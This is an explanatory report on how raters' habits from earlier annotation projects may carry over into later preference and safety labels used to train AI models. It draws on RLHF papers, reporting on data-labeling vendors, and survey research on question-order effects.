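# How carryover between annotation projects contaminates human preference and safety labels

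## Preference labels, safety labels and what carryover means

A rater is someone whom AI companies pay to compare or grade the answers of their models. The companies then train their models on these judgments, so a habit that raters bring to the work can end up in the model. The work comes in projects. A project is a batch of labeling for one client and one purpose, and its guidelines are the written rules on what counts as a good or a safe answer. (Research papers also call raters annotators, labelers or crowdworkers.)

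Suppose a rater spends a month on a project whose guidelines favor full, direct answers. In a typical item, a user asks how many painkiller tablets in a day are too many. One answer gives the number, the early signs of an overdose and what to do about them. The other gives no number and tells the user to call a pharmacist. The rater learns to pick the first, and makes a few thousand similar choices. After the contract ends, the rater moves, as raters often do, to another client's project, whose guidelines favor caution on any question about medicines. When the painkiller question comes up again, the rater still leans toward the first answer, despite having read the new guidelines, which favor the second.

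If the month on the first project caused that lean, the lean is carryover. No study appears to have measured carryover directly in preference data, so most claims about it are based on related evidence and arithmetic.

### How raters make the labels

A preference label records which of two or more answers a rater judged better. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine answers give 36 pairs. At Anthropic, raters chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the one they chose (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Raters also recorded how strong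 their preference was, on a scale that had eight steps according to Nathan Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook. The training used only which reply the rater preferred.

Safety labels record whether, or how badly, a text breaks a safety rule. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset, raters first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm and marked the pair safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), has 19 categories, and an answer counts as safe only if it fits none of them. Some datasets grade the severity of harm instead. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reproduces a scale from 0 for no harm to 3 for consequences such as large-scale casualties.

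An annotator can prefer an answer that is unsafe. Meta collected over a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), and for the safety comparisons it also recorded which of the two answers were safe. In 35 percent of the safety comparisons neither was, so the preference label means only that the annotator preferred one unsafe answer to another.

Helpfulness and safety can also conflict, since instructions for making a bomb may be very helpful to the person who wants them. Meta therefore wrote separate guidelines for each. The Anthropic team used nearly identical screens for two tasks with opposite rules, so anyone who did both had to switch rules. Raters chose the more helpful reply in the helpfulness task and the more harmful one in the red-teaming task, where they tried to provoke the model into misbehaving.

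A developer who wants such labels today usually goes through a data vendor. The two agree on instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The labels then arrive in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found that developers rarely state which aim comes first when helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness conflict, and disclose little about how they select and train raters. AI models now make many of these comparisons, though nobody outside the labs knows what share, and human labels remain in use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material, as does Google's data summary for Gemma 4.

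### From labels to a trained model

No company can hire enough raters to judge every answer a model writes during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the preference labels to give any answer a score. The usual tool is a formula from 1952, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls the backbone of reward modeling. If two answers y1 and y2 have scores r1 and r2, then

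P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r1 - r2)))

If the direct answer about painkillers scores 2 and the cautious one scores 1, the difference is 1. The formula then gives 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73, so it predicts that raters will prefer the direct answer about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. It adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible, so if 73 of 100 raters chose the direct answer, the best-fitting gap is about 1. (Real datasets seldom have a hundred labels for one pair, so the reward model has to generalize from many similar pairs.) If some of those 73 choices were carried over from an earlier project, the gap is too wide, and no one can tell from the labels alone.

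The scores match raters' choices much better when one answer is clearly better than the other. The safety reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with raters on 94 percent of the pairs where they had called one answer significantly better, but on 55 percent where they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. A small outside influence presumably also changes a rater's choice most easily when the answers are close. Mixing standards can also make a model's predicted probabilities less accurate. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained only on helpfulness labels predicted raters' choices with very accurate probabilities, while one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly under-confident. Researchers still fit reward models to such mixtures with the same formula, for example in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026).

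Next comes the language model itself. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the quantity to maximize was, in its main part,

r(x, y) - β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it had before this stage, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from its starting point. The penalty limits how much the model can exploit quirks of the reward model. Raters take no part in this stage, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

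Developers can also reuse a reward model from an earlier project. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its prompts for this stage from Anthropic's 2022 dataset but does not train on that dataset's labels. It gets every score from an existing reward model in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) series, whose developers combined human judgment with labels from language models. A shift in one group's labels could therefore affect the work of other developers who never hired raters.

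### Carryover and five things that look like it

Carryover is a change in the labels a rater gives under one project's guidelines, caused by the rater's earlier work on another project. It cannot be observed in a single label, because that would require comparing the label the rater gave with the one the same rater would have given to the same item, under the same guidelines, without the earlier project. Odd labels also have many other causes.

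Some raters are stricter than others whatever the item, a trait usually called severity, and they were strict before their first project. Raters also disagree about values. One may think adults should get plain answers about drugs, while another thinks a chatbot is the wrong place to get them. In *BeaverTails*, raters agreed about 82 percent of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only about 61 percent of the time on which of two answers was less harmful, where coin flips would agree half the time. Agreement that low can occur without any influence from raters' earlier projects.

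Fatigue is easier to distinguish from carryover, at least in principle, because it doesn't depend on what the earlier guidelines contained. A rater who arrives tired from a cautious project should be about as careless as one who arrives tired from a permissive project, whereas carryover would make the two label differently. Order effects within one project also differ from carryover, because they come from the sequence of items while the guidelines stay the same. For example, a mildly rude answer may look harmless right after twenty vile ones.

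Sometimes the guidelines themselves change. Ouyang and colleagues report that their instructions "evolved over the course of the project" as they better understood what they wanted to measure. Early and late labels may then differ because raters correctly followed different instructions.

The InstructGPT work also contains a much closer parallel to the painkiller case. Raters had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, then put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same team of about 40 people did both, so in effect they worked on two projects with opposed priorities. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure whether the first priority affected the later judgments, but they did hire a separate group who had labeled no training data, and that group ranked the models in much the same way. This is weak evidence against very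 large carryover. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, a margin so wide that a shift on the few items where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict would hardly show. The separate group had also skipped the screening test, so the two groups differed in more than their labeling history.

It helps to write a label as a sum:

label = item + rater + current guidelines + earlier guidelines + chance

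A positive term pushes the rater toward the cautious answer and a negative term toward the direct one, and the rater picks whichever side the total falls on. With invented numbers, the painkiller item might contribute -0.2 because the direct answer is better written, the rater -0.1, and the current guidelines +0.8. The total is +0.5, so the rater picks the cautious answer. If the earlier guidelines contribute -0.6, the total drops to -0.1 and the label flips to the direct answer.

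The rater term includes severity and personal values, and revising the guidelines changes the third term. Fatigue and order effects are grouped with chance here, though a fuller version would give them their own terms. The fourth term is carryover, the subject of this report. Its size and sign are unknown. The rater may drift toward the old standard (assimilation) or overcorrect away from it (contrast).

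A plain sum is a simplification. The fourth term matters most on conflict items, which the two projects' guidelines label differently, because on other items old habits and new rules mostly lead to the same label. An analyst with labels from only one project can't separate the fourth term from the second, because a rater who looks lenient may be lenient by temperament or may have just worked for a lenient client.

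### Whose standard the labels should meet

Calling carryover "contamination" implies that earlier work has spoiled a label that would otherwise have been correct. This makes sense only if something determines which label is correct. In the painkiller case, the second client's guidelines do that.

Some projects have no such rule. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean, hoping to get more varied data. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the resulting data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that raters had interpreted the task very differently. Some treated conversations about farts as harmful, while others asked the model about violent crimes. A rater who brought a standard from an earlier job to that project broke no written rule about harm. Old habits plausibly affect labels most in such projects, where the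 instructions leave the most room for interpretation, though nobody has shown this.

Whether the fourth term is an error therefore depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles: extension, evidence and authority. Coyne does not discuss raters who change projects, but the distinction is quite useful for classifying the painkiller case.

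On the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. If a label differs from the one the designers would have chosen, the designers have good reason to overrule it. The rater who still picks the direct answer has made a mistake, even if they sincerely prefer it.

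On the evidence model, which is how Coyne reads the Anthropic work, raters give the designers information they don't already have. That information may be about a fact, such as whether a dose is dangerous. In that case, a month on medical questions could have taught the rater something and improved the later labels. Or it may be about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive. A rater whose sense of offense has shifted under one client's rules then represents the public less well, even if every answer is honest.

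Carryover is hardest to call contamination under the authority model. In this model, raters settle the question because they are a random or representative group, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature". Legislators who change their minds after a month's work on something else have made no error. Likewise, if the first project persuaded a rater that people deserve straight answers about medicines, choosing the direct answer is a sincere vote. One can still object to the makeup of the group. Full-time raters who have all spent the past year under the same client's rules are hardly a random sample of the public, and on Coyne's account their authority depends largely on how they were selected.

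Raters may not know whether they are supposed to apply the developer's rules or give their own opinion. Coyne points out that the InstructGPT instructions told raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but left it unclear whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own sense of those words. Lambert lists it as an open question whether raters follow instructions or their own values. Two raters with the same habit from an earlier project could give identical labels, even though one is misapplying the developer's rules and the other is giving an honest opinion.

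Commercial projects with detailed guidelines, agreed in advance down to the corner cases, mostly fit the extension model. "Contamination" is a fair word for carryover in these projects, though it may not fit every question. Coyne recommends that developers choose a model separately for each quality they ask about, because tone is largely the developer's business, while the public should have a say in whether a chatbot takes a stand on a disputed election. A preference for chatty answers left over from an earlier project would then be an error in the tone labels, but the same rater's leftover view about elections might be legitimate public input.

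## How raters come to work under conflicting guidelines

Carryover requires that the same people work on more than one project and that the projects' guidelines call for different labels on at least some items. Raters describe moving between projects, sometimes very quickly, and published guidelines do conflict, although the clearest examples date from 2022. Outsiders have no way to count how often raters meet an item where the new rules conflict with their habits.

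### How the work reaches raters

Data vendors keep large pools of people whom they can move between clients. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been Mercor clients, so two competing developers have drawn on the same pool, though this doesn't prove that any one person worked for both.

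Better evidence comes from people who reviewed chatbot conversations for Meta. Meta finds such contractors through Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns, and another called Alignerr. In *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, Smith (2025) reports that four of them told Business Insider they saw users' unredacted personal data more often in Meta's projects than in similar projects for other Silicon Valley clients. Their complaint was about privacy, and four people is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that they had done the same kind of job for rival companies, as in the painkiller example.

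GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, assigns its workers to support Google engineers on projects that include the Gemini assistant, The Nation (2025) reported. Such a rater may work only on Google projects and can still pass through several sets of guidelines, because Google has long paid raters to grade search results too. For example, the same person might grade search pages in spring and Gemini's answers in summer.

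At OpenAI, contractors have some say in which tasks they do. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents about a program in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. They choose a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and rate and critique a set of answers. Two people with the same contract can therefore end up with different labeling histories, partly by their own choice.

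A second article reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors and that several have lost their jobs for using AI to do the work (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). This is another practice that can look like carryover. A rater who pastes a task into a chatbot may submit the chatbot's answer as their own preference. If another company trained that chatbot, that company's standards can reach the labels even though the rater never worked there.

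### Short contracts and sudden endings

The fastest documented sequence of projects is in *I Work in Hollywood*, where the screenwriter Fowler (2026) counted 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. In a passage that Longreads (2026) excerpted, she was "hired and fired" on seven projects over four platforms between February and April 2026. Both counts average a new project about every 12 or 13 days, if the contracts came one after another. Some may have overlapped, in which case she worked under two sets of rules in the same week.

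She writes that the dismissals were always abrupt and could come in the middle of a task. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change, and other companies said roughly the same. When a project stops without warning, there is presumably no time to tell raters which of its rules to forget.

Fowler is one person, and perhaps an extreme case. Some of her work was also writing rubrics, checklists of what a good answer must contain, rather than comparing answers. But old habits could do more damage in rubrics, because a misjudged comparison spoils one label, while a rubric that reflects a previous client's taste could affect every answer graded with it.

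A Mercor worker who uses the pseudonym Katya describes a similar sequence. Her first project was to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Mercor paused it two days after she started and canceled it a few days later. Several days after that, the company offered her a job evaluating conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users, on criteria such as the chatbot's tone and how well it followed instructions. The onboarding call was scheduled for 45 minutes after she was to sign. Her third project resembled the first, except that she also had to write requests that would make the model fail. It is unknown whether the three sets of guidelines conflicted.

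Sometimes a whole workforce moves together. On November 11, 2025, Mercor told the contractors on a project called Musen that it was ending, and soon offered them places on a new one, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21 (Ngo, 2025, *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). Musen had involved thousands of people, who tagged the contents of Instagram videos for Meta. Those who moved to Nova found that the job was exactly the same. This transfer probably caused no carryover of the kind at issue, since their old habits were still correct. A new project name is therefore not enough to show that the work has changed.

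Working conditions may make it harder to learn new guidelines. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. In the survey, 87 percent said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among workers with a target time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. The survey covered working conditions but did not examine labels, and the union and advocacy group that ran it campaign on the workers' behalf. If the figures are roughly right, many raters start on unfamiliar guidelines with little training and little time to look things up.

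Reading the guidelines can cost a rater money. Mercor tracks working time to the second, and one of its workers, a television writer who goes by Chris, switched off the tracking software while he read instructions so that his recorded time on tasks would be shorter. He also says that when workers asked managers for guidance, the managers might reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment." A rater who had just come from another client would have formed some of that judgment on that client's project.

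The same union survey suggests why people take on several projects. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent said they got paid for time without tasks. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Signing up with a second platform is an obvious way to fill the time between tasks, though the published figures don't show how many respondents did.

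### Conflicts in the published instructions

The 2022 papers remain useful because they describe what raters were asked to do. InstructGPT, for example, reversed its priorities for raters between the training data and the final evaluations, which is a plain case of conflicting guidelines.

Anthropic asked raters to pick the more helpful reply in its helpfulness task and the more harmful one in its red-teaming task. If one reply is polite and correct and the other is insulting and wrong, a rater should pick the polite reply in the first task and the insulting one in the second. But if a user asks how to build a bomb and only one reply explains it, a rater who follows the rules literally picks that reply in both tasks. These choices have opposite meanings, because a developer who wants a harmless model has to treat the reply picked in red-teaming as the worse one.

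A rater who slipped back into red-teaming during the helpfulness task would mark the insulting reply as more helpful. Most raters would presumably catch such an obvious mistake. A small shift in how much caution seems reasonable would be much harder for both the rater and the client to notice.

Meta had separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. DeepMind divided the task further and had raters check answers against individual rules (Glaese and colleagues, 2022). Coyne quotes two of these rules, one against threatening statements and one that reads "Do not offer financial advice". Hardly any raters would need to adjust to the first, but the second could surprise a rater whose last client wanted the most useful answer possible.

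Projects also differ in how much they want raters to think for themselves. OpenAI's researchers counted it against InstructGPT applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic's team did not filter on agreement. It chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. Anthropic's team hoped for diverse opinions, but a rater who came from OpenAI's project would already have been tested on matching researchers' answers. If that rater kept trying to guess what the researchers wanted, the labels would break no written rule, but the data would be less varied.

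Some of what raters learn is never written into the guidelines. The InstructGPT researchers answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and Anthropic kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne criticizes the Slack channel because it diluted the raters' independent judgment with the designers' own, while granting that it may have been necessary in practice. The chat rooms also matter for carryover, because two projects with identical written instructions could still teach different habits if their managers settled the hard cases differently. Comparing only the documents would not reveal this conflict.

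Even the wording of a question can create a conflict. Coyne contrasts two invented questions, "Which best fits company policy?" and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" A mild joke about a politician might break a company's policy but offend hardly anyone. Someone who has spent months applying policies could easily answer the second question as if it were the first.

Preferred style can also differ between projects. An earlier OpenAI project (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) aimed for good summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, or about 35 English words. A rater who learned to prize brevity there might later undervalue a thorough chatbot answer. Such differences have little to do with safety, but they could affect many preference labels because almost every pair of answers differs in length.

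### Newer rules

Developers now publish more about how their models should behave than they did in 2022, though much less about what they tell raters. The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public set of rules for its models, illustrates the conflict between helpfulness and harm with a user who wants help harming another person. OpenAI resolves the conflict by having the model follow instructions from users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or extra caution. Another developer could accept the same two aims but define the categories differently, and items that fall in one developer's categories but not the other's would be conflict items.

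The boundaries also change over time. OpenAI promises in its October 2025 *Model Spec* to keep updating the document in response to feedback and lessons from serving users. If such a change reaches the raters' guidelines, a rater who stays with OpenAI, like one who changes clients, has to assign a different label under the new rules while the old ones are more familiar.

The Project Lily documents give a partial view of what OpenAI tells raters in 2026. By their standard, an excellent answer should show an understanding of what the user intends, help accurately, and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to the documents Cox saw, contractors also trained ChatGPT not to present itself as human-like and to flatter users less. Suppose a user returns after a few days and asks, "Did you miss me?" The Lily rules favor a reply that says a chatbot doesn't miss people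 and asks how the week went over one that says, "Yes, very much." Anthropic's 2022 instructions mostly left the meaning of "helpful" to raters, so a rater following them could have chosen the affectionate reply without breaking any rule.

This could matter for people who work on both OpenAI's and Meta's chatbots. The Meta contractors in Smith's article saw many users talk to the AI as they would to a friend or even a romantic partner, so replies to affectionate messages must have come up often. If Meta's guidelines allowed more warmth than OpenAI's, raters who moved between the two would regularly meet items on which the guidelines conflict. The article doesn't establish whether this happened.

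### One question under two sets of rules

DeepMind's rule on financial advice and InstructGPT's priorities for training data make a conflict easy to trace. Suppose a user writes:

"I have $5,000 in savings and owe $5,000 on a credit card at 24 percent interest. Should I pay off the card or invest the money?"

The direct answer says to pay off most of the card now and keep a little cash for emergencies. It explains that a $5,000 balance costs about $1,200 a year in interest and no ordinary investment reliably earns that much. The cautious answer says the assistant can't give financial advice, explains in general terms how interest works, and suggests a nonprofit debt counselor.

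Suppose a user asks for financial advice and one answer gives it directly while another is more cautious. An InstructGPT rater labeling training data had to put helpfulness first, so they would prefer the direct answer, which does what the user asked and gets the arithmetic right. Under DeepMind's rule, a rater has to decide whether each answer offers financial advice, so the direct answer breaks the rule and the cautious one passes. The first label compares two answers and the second judges a single answer, but a model trained on the first would learn to give such advice, while a model trained on the second would learn to hold back.

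Carryover could spoil either label. A rater who came from DeepMind's project might see the advice as a fault and choose the cautious answer for InstructGPT. A rater who moved from InstructGPT to DeepMind's project might fail to mark the direct answer as a violation, because the advice is good. Either error would look like an ordinary mistake to the client.

Whether an item creates a conflict depends on the particular pair of guidelines. InstructGPT's final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The direct answer to the same question is true and seems harmless, so raters would probably still prefer it, and the reversal of priorities creates no conflict. It could create one if the user asked instead where to borrow $500 today without a credit check. A list of payday lenders is exactly what the user asked for, but it might leave them in expensive debt. The training-data rule favors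 the list, while the evaluation rule favors an answer that steers the user toward something safer.

To estimate how many conflict items two real projects share, an analyst would have to check a large sample of prompts against both sets of guidelines, but most current commercial projects keep their guidelines confidential.

### What the companies have not published

No vendor or developer appears to have published how many of its raters also work on other projects. The number of contractors on Google's various projects isn't public either. The Nation reported an estimate, from someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters, of up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten firms.

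The order in which raters do their projects is just as poorly known, and it could matter as much as the overlap. If half the raters on a project came from a stricter client and half from a more lenient one, their leftover habits might roughly cancel out in the average, although individual labels would still be less reliable. If nearly all of them came from the same client, their habits would shift the average in one direction. The move from Musen to Nova shows that a vendor can invite thousands of people from one project to another at once. The work stayed the same in that case, but a similar transfer between projects with conflicting guidelines would bring in raters with mostly the same habits, so little of the effect would cancel out.

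There is also no public data on the gaps between projects. Katya's first gap lasted a week or two, while people who hold several contracts at once may have no gap. How much a long break matters should depend on whether old habits fade.

Confidentiality keeps clients from finding out which rules their raters learned on earlier projects. Managers commonly refer to a project by a code name and to the customer only as "the client". Workers who learn the customer's identity are not allowed to tell even their colleagues, and a Mercor agreement lets workers describe their work only in broad generalities. Many raters would have to break a contract to answer a new client's questions about their earlier projects' rules.

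Vendors must hold much of the missing information, since they need to know who worked on which project, and when, to pay people. They could count the overlap and gaps between projects on their own platforms without revealing any client's guidelines. But each vendor would have only part of the record for someone like Fowler, with contracts on five platforms.

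## How one survey question changes the answer to the next

Since the 1940s, survey researchers have run experiments on how one question changes the answer to the next, an effect closely related to carryover. They ask two random groups the same two questions in opposite orders. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the order must be the cause. The differences can be large, but the two questions usually come minutes apart in a single interview, while raters change projects over days or weeks.

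Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, point out that labelers, like people taking a web survey, read a prompt and choose among fixed options. A question such as which answer is more helpful also asks for an opinion. *Position* uses a standard account of how people answer survey questions, by Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, to explain where labels can go wrong.

### Four steps to an answer

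On this account, people understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgment, and report it using the given options. They can skip steps or go back, for example when the options make them reread the question. An earlier question can interfere with any step, and an earlier project plausibly could too.

An earlier question can change how people understand a later one. People who have just rated their marriage may think a question about their life as a whole is about everything except the marriage, since they have already covered that. Similarly, a rater who comes from a project where "harmful" included any specific dose of a medicine may read the word the same way in the new guidelines, even if the new client means only instructions for hurting someone.

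At the recall step, the marriage question can instead make people give their marriage more weight when they judge their life, because it is already on their minds. Similarly, a rater who has spent a month on a cautious medical project might think of liver failure as soon as a user mentions painkillers.

People form a judgment by weighing what they recall, often against some standard, and an earlier question can change that standard. A block of metal feels light to someone who has just lifted a much heavier one. Similarly, the worst answers on one project might make the answers on the next seem better to a rater.

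The answer options can affect how people report a judgment. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated tests of 13 psychological effects with 36 groups of participants. In one test, people reported how much television they watched. Fewer reported more than two and a half hours a day when that was the top option than when the scale ran from two and a half hours up to four and a half. People seem to use the scale as a hint about what is normal. A rater used to one client's severity scale might carry a sense of what is normal from that scale to the next client's, but this is a guess, because the experiment changed the scale people were answering on, not one they had used earlier.

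### Reporters, abortion and marriage

The best-known order effect comes from a 1948 survey in which Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether Communist reporters should be allowed into the United States to send news home. When this question came first, 37 percent said yes. When it followed a question about whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73 percent said yes. The usual explanation is that most Americans wanted their own reporters admitted and that, once they had said so, fairness made it harder to refuse the other side.

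Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect, according to Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*. The 2014 project by Klein and colleagues replaced the Communist country with North Korea, or a local equivalent outside the United States. Across 6,276 people the effect was 0.30 in standard deviation units (Cohen's d). With two groups of equal size, that means a gap of at most about 15 percentage points. (They list the original effect as only 0.16, which doesn't fit 37 against 73 percent. A gap that wide would be nearly 0.8.)

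Stark and colleagues tested the fairness explanation with a similar pair of questions, on whether labor unions and businesses may spend money to influence elections. In 1947, support for union spending fell from 23 to 16 percent when the question about businesses came first, and support for business spending rose from 13 to 24 percent when the question about unions came first. In 2014 the American shifts were about 5 points each. If fairness is the cause, the order should matter only where people already favor one side. The results abroad roughly fit this prediction. The order made no difference in the four samples where people viewed unions and businesses alike, but it nearly always mattered in the seven where they favored one.

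In the reporters experiment, the second answer moved toward the first, which is called assimilation. Schuman and Presser found contrast, where the second answer moves away from the first, in a 1979 survey about abortion. Sixty-one percent of Americans surveyed said a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion when they were asked about this first. Only 48 percent said this after answering a question about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. One explanation is that a very strong reason for abortion makes the next one look weak. Order had little effect on support for abortion in the case of a defect, which was 84 percent when that question came first and 83 percent when it came second.

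The abortion effect has held up well. Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in 12 countries between 2013 and 2015. In one American sample, support for letting the married woman have an abortion fell from 65 to 55 percent. In another it fell by 5.5 points, on the edge of statistical significance. Two German samples showed drops of about 21 points. Japan was the only country with no clear effect.

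The explanation has less support. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, people considered the two reasons equally good, so neither should have made the other look weak, but support for the married woman fell by 3 to 11 points. Survey researchers can predict this effect in a new country fairly reliably, but they aren't sure what causes it.

Education made no consistent difference to the abortion effect or the one about unions and businesses, so a vendor can't assume that raters with degrees are immune.

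The marriage example has a much worse record. In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Mai reported an experiment in which 100 people rated their satisfaction with their relationship and with their life as a whole. When the general question came first, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. When the relationship question came first, the correlation was 0.67. Apparently, thinking about a happy or unhappy relationship first influenced how people rated their life as a whole.

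Klein also led a second replication project, *Many Labs 2* (2018), which tried this with 7,460 people. The correlation was 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. Other tasks in the session might have interfered, so the researchers separately analyzed 470 people at sites where these questions opened the session. The correlation was 0.41 in both orders. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt in its entry *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*.

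### Toward the old standard or away from it

Schwarz also helped develop the inclusion/exclusion model, the main theory of when assimilation and contrast occur. Bless and Schwarz (2010) give its fullest statement in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*. They propose that people who evaluate something form two mental pictures on the spot, one of the thing itself (the target) and one of what they compare it with (the standard). Both draw on whatever comes to mind most easily. A bad memory makes the target look worse if it becomes part of the target (assimilation) and better if it becomes part of the standard (contrast).

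*Mental Construal Processes* (Schwarz and Bless, 2007) describes an experiment in which one cue had opposite effects. Germans who were first asked to think about a politician involved in a scandal had less trust in politicians in general, but more trust in every specific politician they were asked about. The disgraced politician belongs to the group "politicians", so thinking about him lowers trust in the group. He can't be part of a different individual, so people compare that individual with him, and the individual seems more honest as a result.

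Bless and Schwarz list three considerations that determine how people use a thought that comes to mind when they judge something. People discard the thought if they believe it occurred to them for an irrelevant reason. They leave it out of their impression of what they are judging if it doesn't seem representative. They also follow the norms of conversation, so they avoid repeating what they have already told the same person.

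Suppose a rater moves from a strict project, which favored caution on medicines, to a lenient one, which favors direct answers. The painkiller question from the first section comes up. Three things might happen:

- The rater thinks of overdose warnings from the old project and treats them as facts about the direct answer. That answer looks dangerous, and the rater picks the cautious one. This is assimilation, and the label is too strict for the new client.
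- The rater thinks of the worst answers from the old project, such as instructions for poisoning someone. They are nothing like the painkiller answer, so they become the standard, and the direct answer looks harmless. This is contrast. It happens to give the right label here, but the same rater might be too lenient with an answer that even the new client would consider unsafe.
- The rater realizes that the worry comes from the old client's rules and sets it aside. If this works, there is no carryover. But people who try to correct for a bias may have to guess how large it is, so the rater could overshoot.

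Contrast from a changed standard should also affect more labels than a correction about one topic. In another German experiment, Bless and Schwarz reminded people that a respected politician held an office that kept him out of party politics. People then thought less of his party, but their views of other parties didn't change, because they had only excluded him from their impression of his own party. A rater who sets aside one old rule about doses should likewise change only their labels on medicines. If their general standard for a bad answer has changed, their labels on insults, weapons and financial advice should change too.

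A shifted standard may matter more for safety labels than for preference labels. If a rater sees two answers as having severity 4 and 2, and marks anything above 3 as unsafe, only the first is marked unsafe. If the old project makes everything look 1.5 points milder, the answers seem to be at 2.5 and 0.5, so the rater marks both as safe but still sees the first as more harmful. Similarly, question order changed the level of support in many of the countries that Stark and colleagues studied, but hardly changed how the countries ranked, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 between the two orders. Preference labels can still change, because they often weigh harm against helpfulness. If the more harmful answer is also the more helpful one, making both look milder could lead the rater to pick it instead.

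The main weakness of the inclusion/exclusion model for this purpose is that the direction of the effect depends on what comes to a rater's mind and how they use it, and a client can observe neither. After a strict project, a researcher could therefore call overly strict labels assimilation and overly lenient labels contrast. The model allows firm predictions mainly when an experimenter controls how people use the information, as in the scandal study. The evidence for assimilation is also weaker than it was in 2010, since the marriage experiment was one of the model's standard illustrations.

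### Question order and behavioral priming

Order effects are easy to confuse with behavioral priming, a line of research with a much worse reputation. In a typical priming study, people encounter a cue with no obvious connection to the later task, such as a flag in the corner of a photo, and the cue supposedly changes their judgments without their noticing. Several well-known priming effects disappeared when researchers repeated the studies with thousands of people. The table compares four of these with two effects in which the earlier material was plainly about the later question. Effect sizes are in standard deviation units unless otherwise noted.

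| What people saw or did first | What they judged next | Original effect | Replication | Replicated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American flag in photos | Political issues | 0.50 | 0.03 | Klein and colleagues |
| Faint picture of $100 bills | Fairness of the social system | 0.80 | -0.02 | Klein and colleagues |
| Copied out a story about an unethical act | Appeal of cleaning products | 1.02 | 0.00 | *Many Labs 2* |
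| Phone named P97 instead of P17 | Share of the phone's sales | 0.30 | 0.04 | *Many Labs 2* |
| Question about American reporters | Whether to admit the other country's reporters | 37 vs. 73 percent | 0.30 | Klein and colleagues |
| Number far too high or low for a quantity | The same quantity | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | Klein and colleagues |

The phone study and the last row both test whether a number influences a later estimate. A number in a product's name had almost no effect, while a number given as information about, say, the population of Chicago had a huge one. Relevance to the later judgment therefore seems to increase carryover a great deal, though a few studies can't establish a general law, and the marriage question failed even though it was clearly relevant to life satisfaction.

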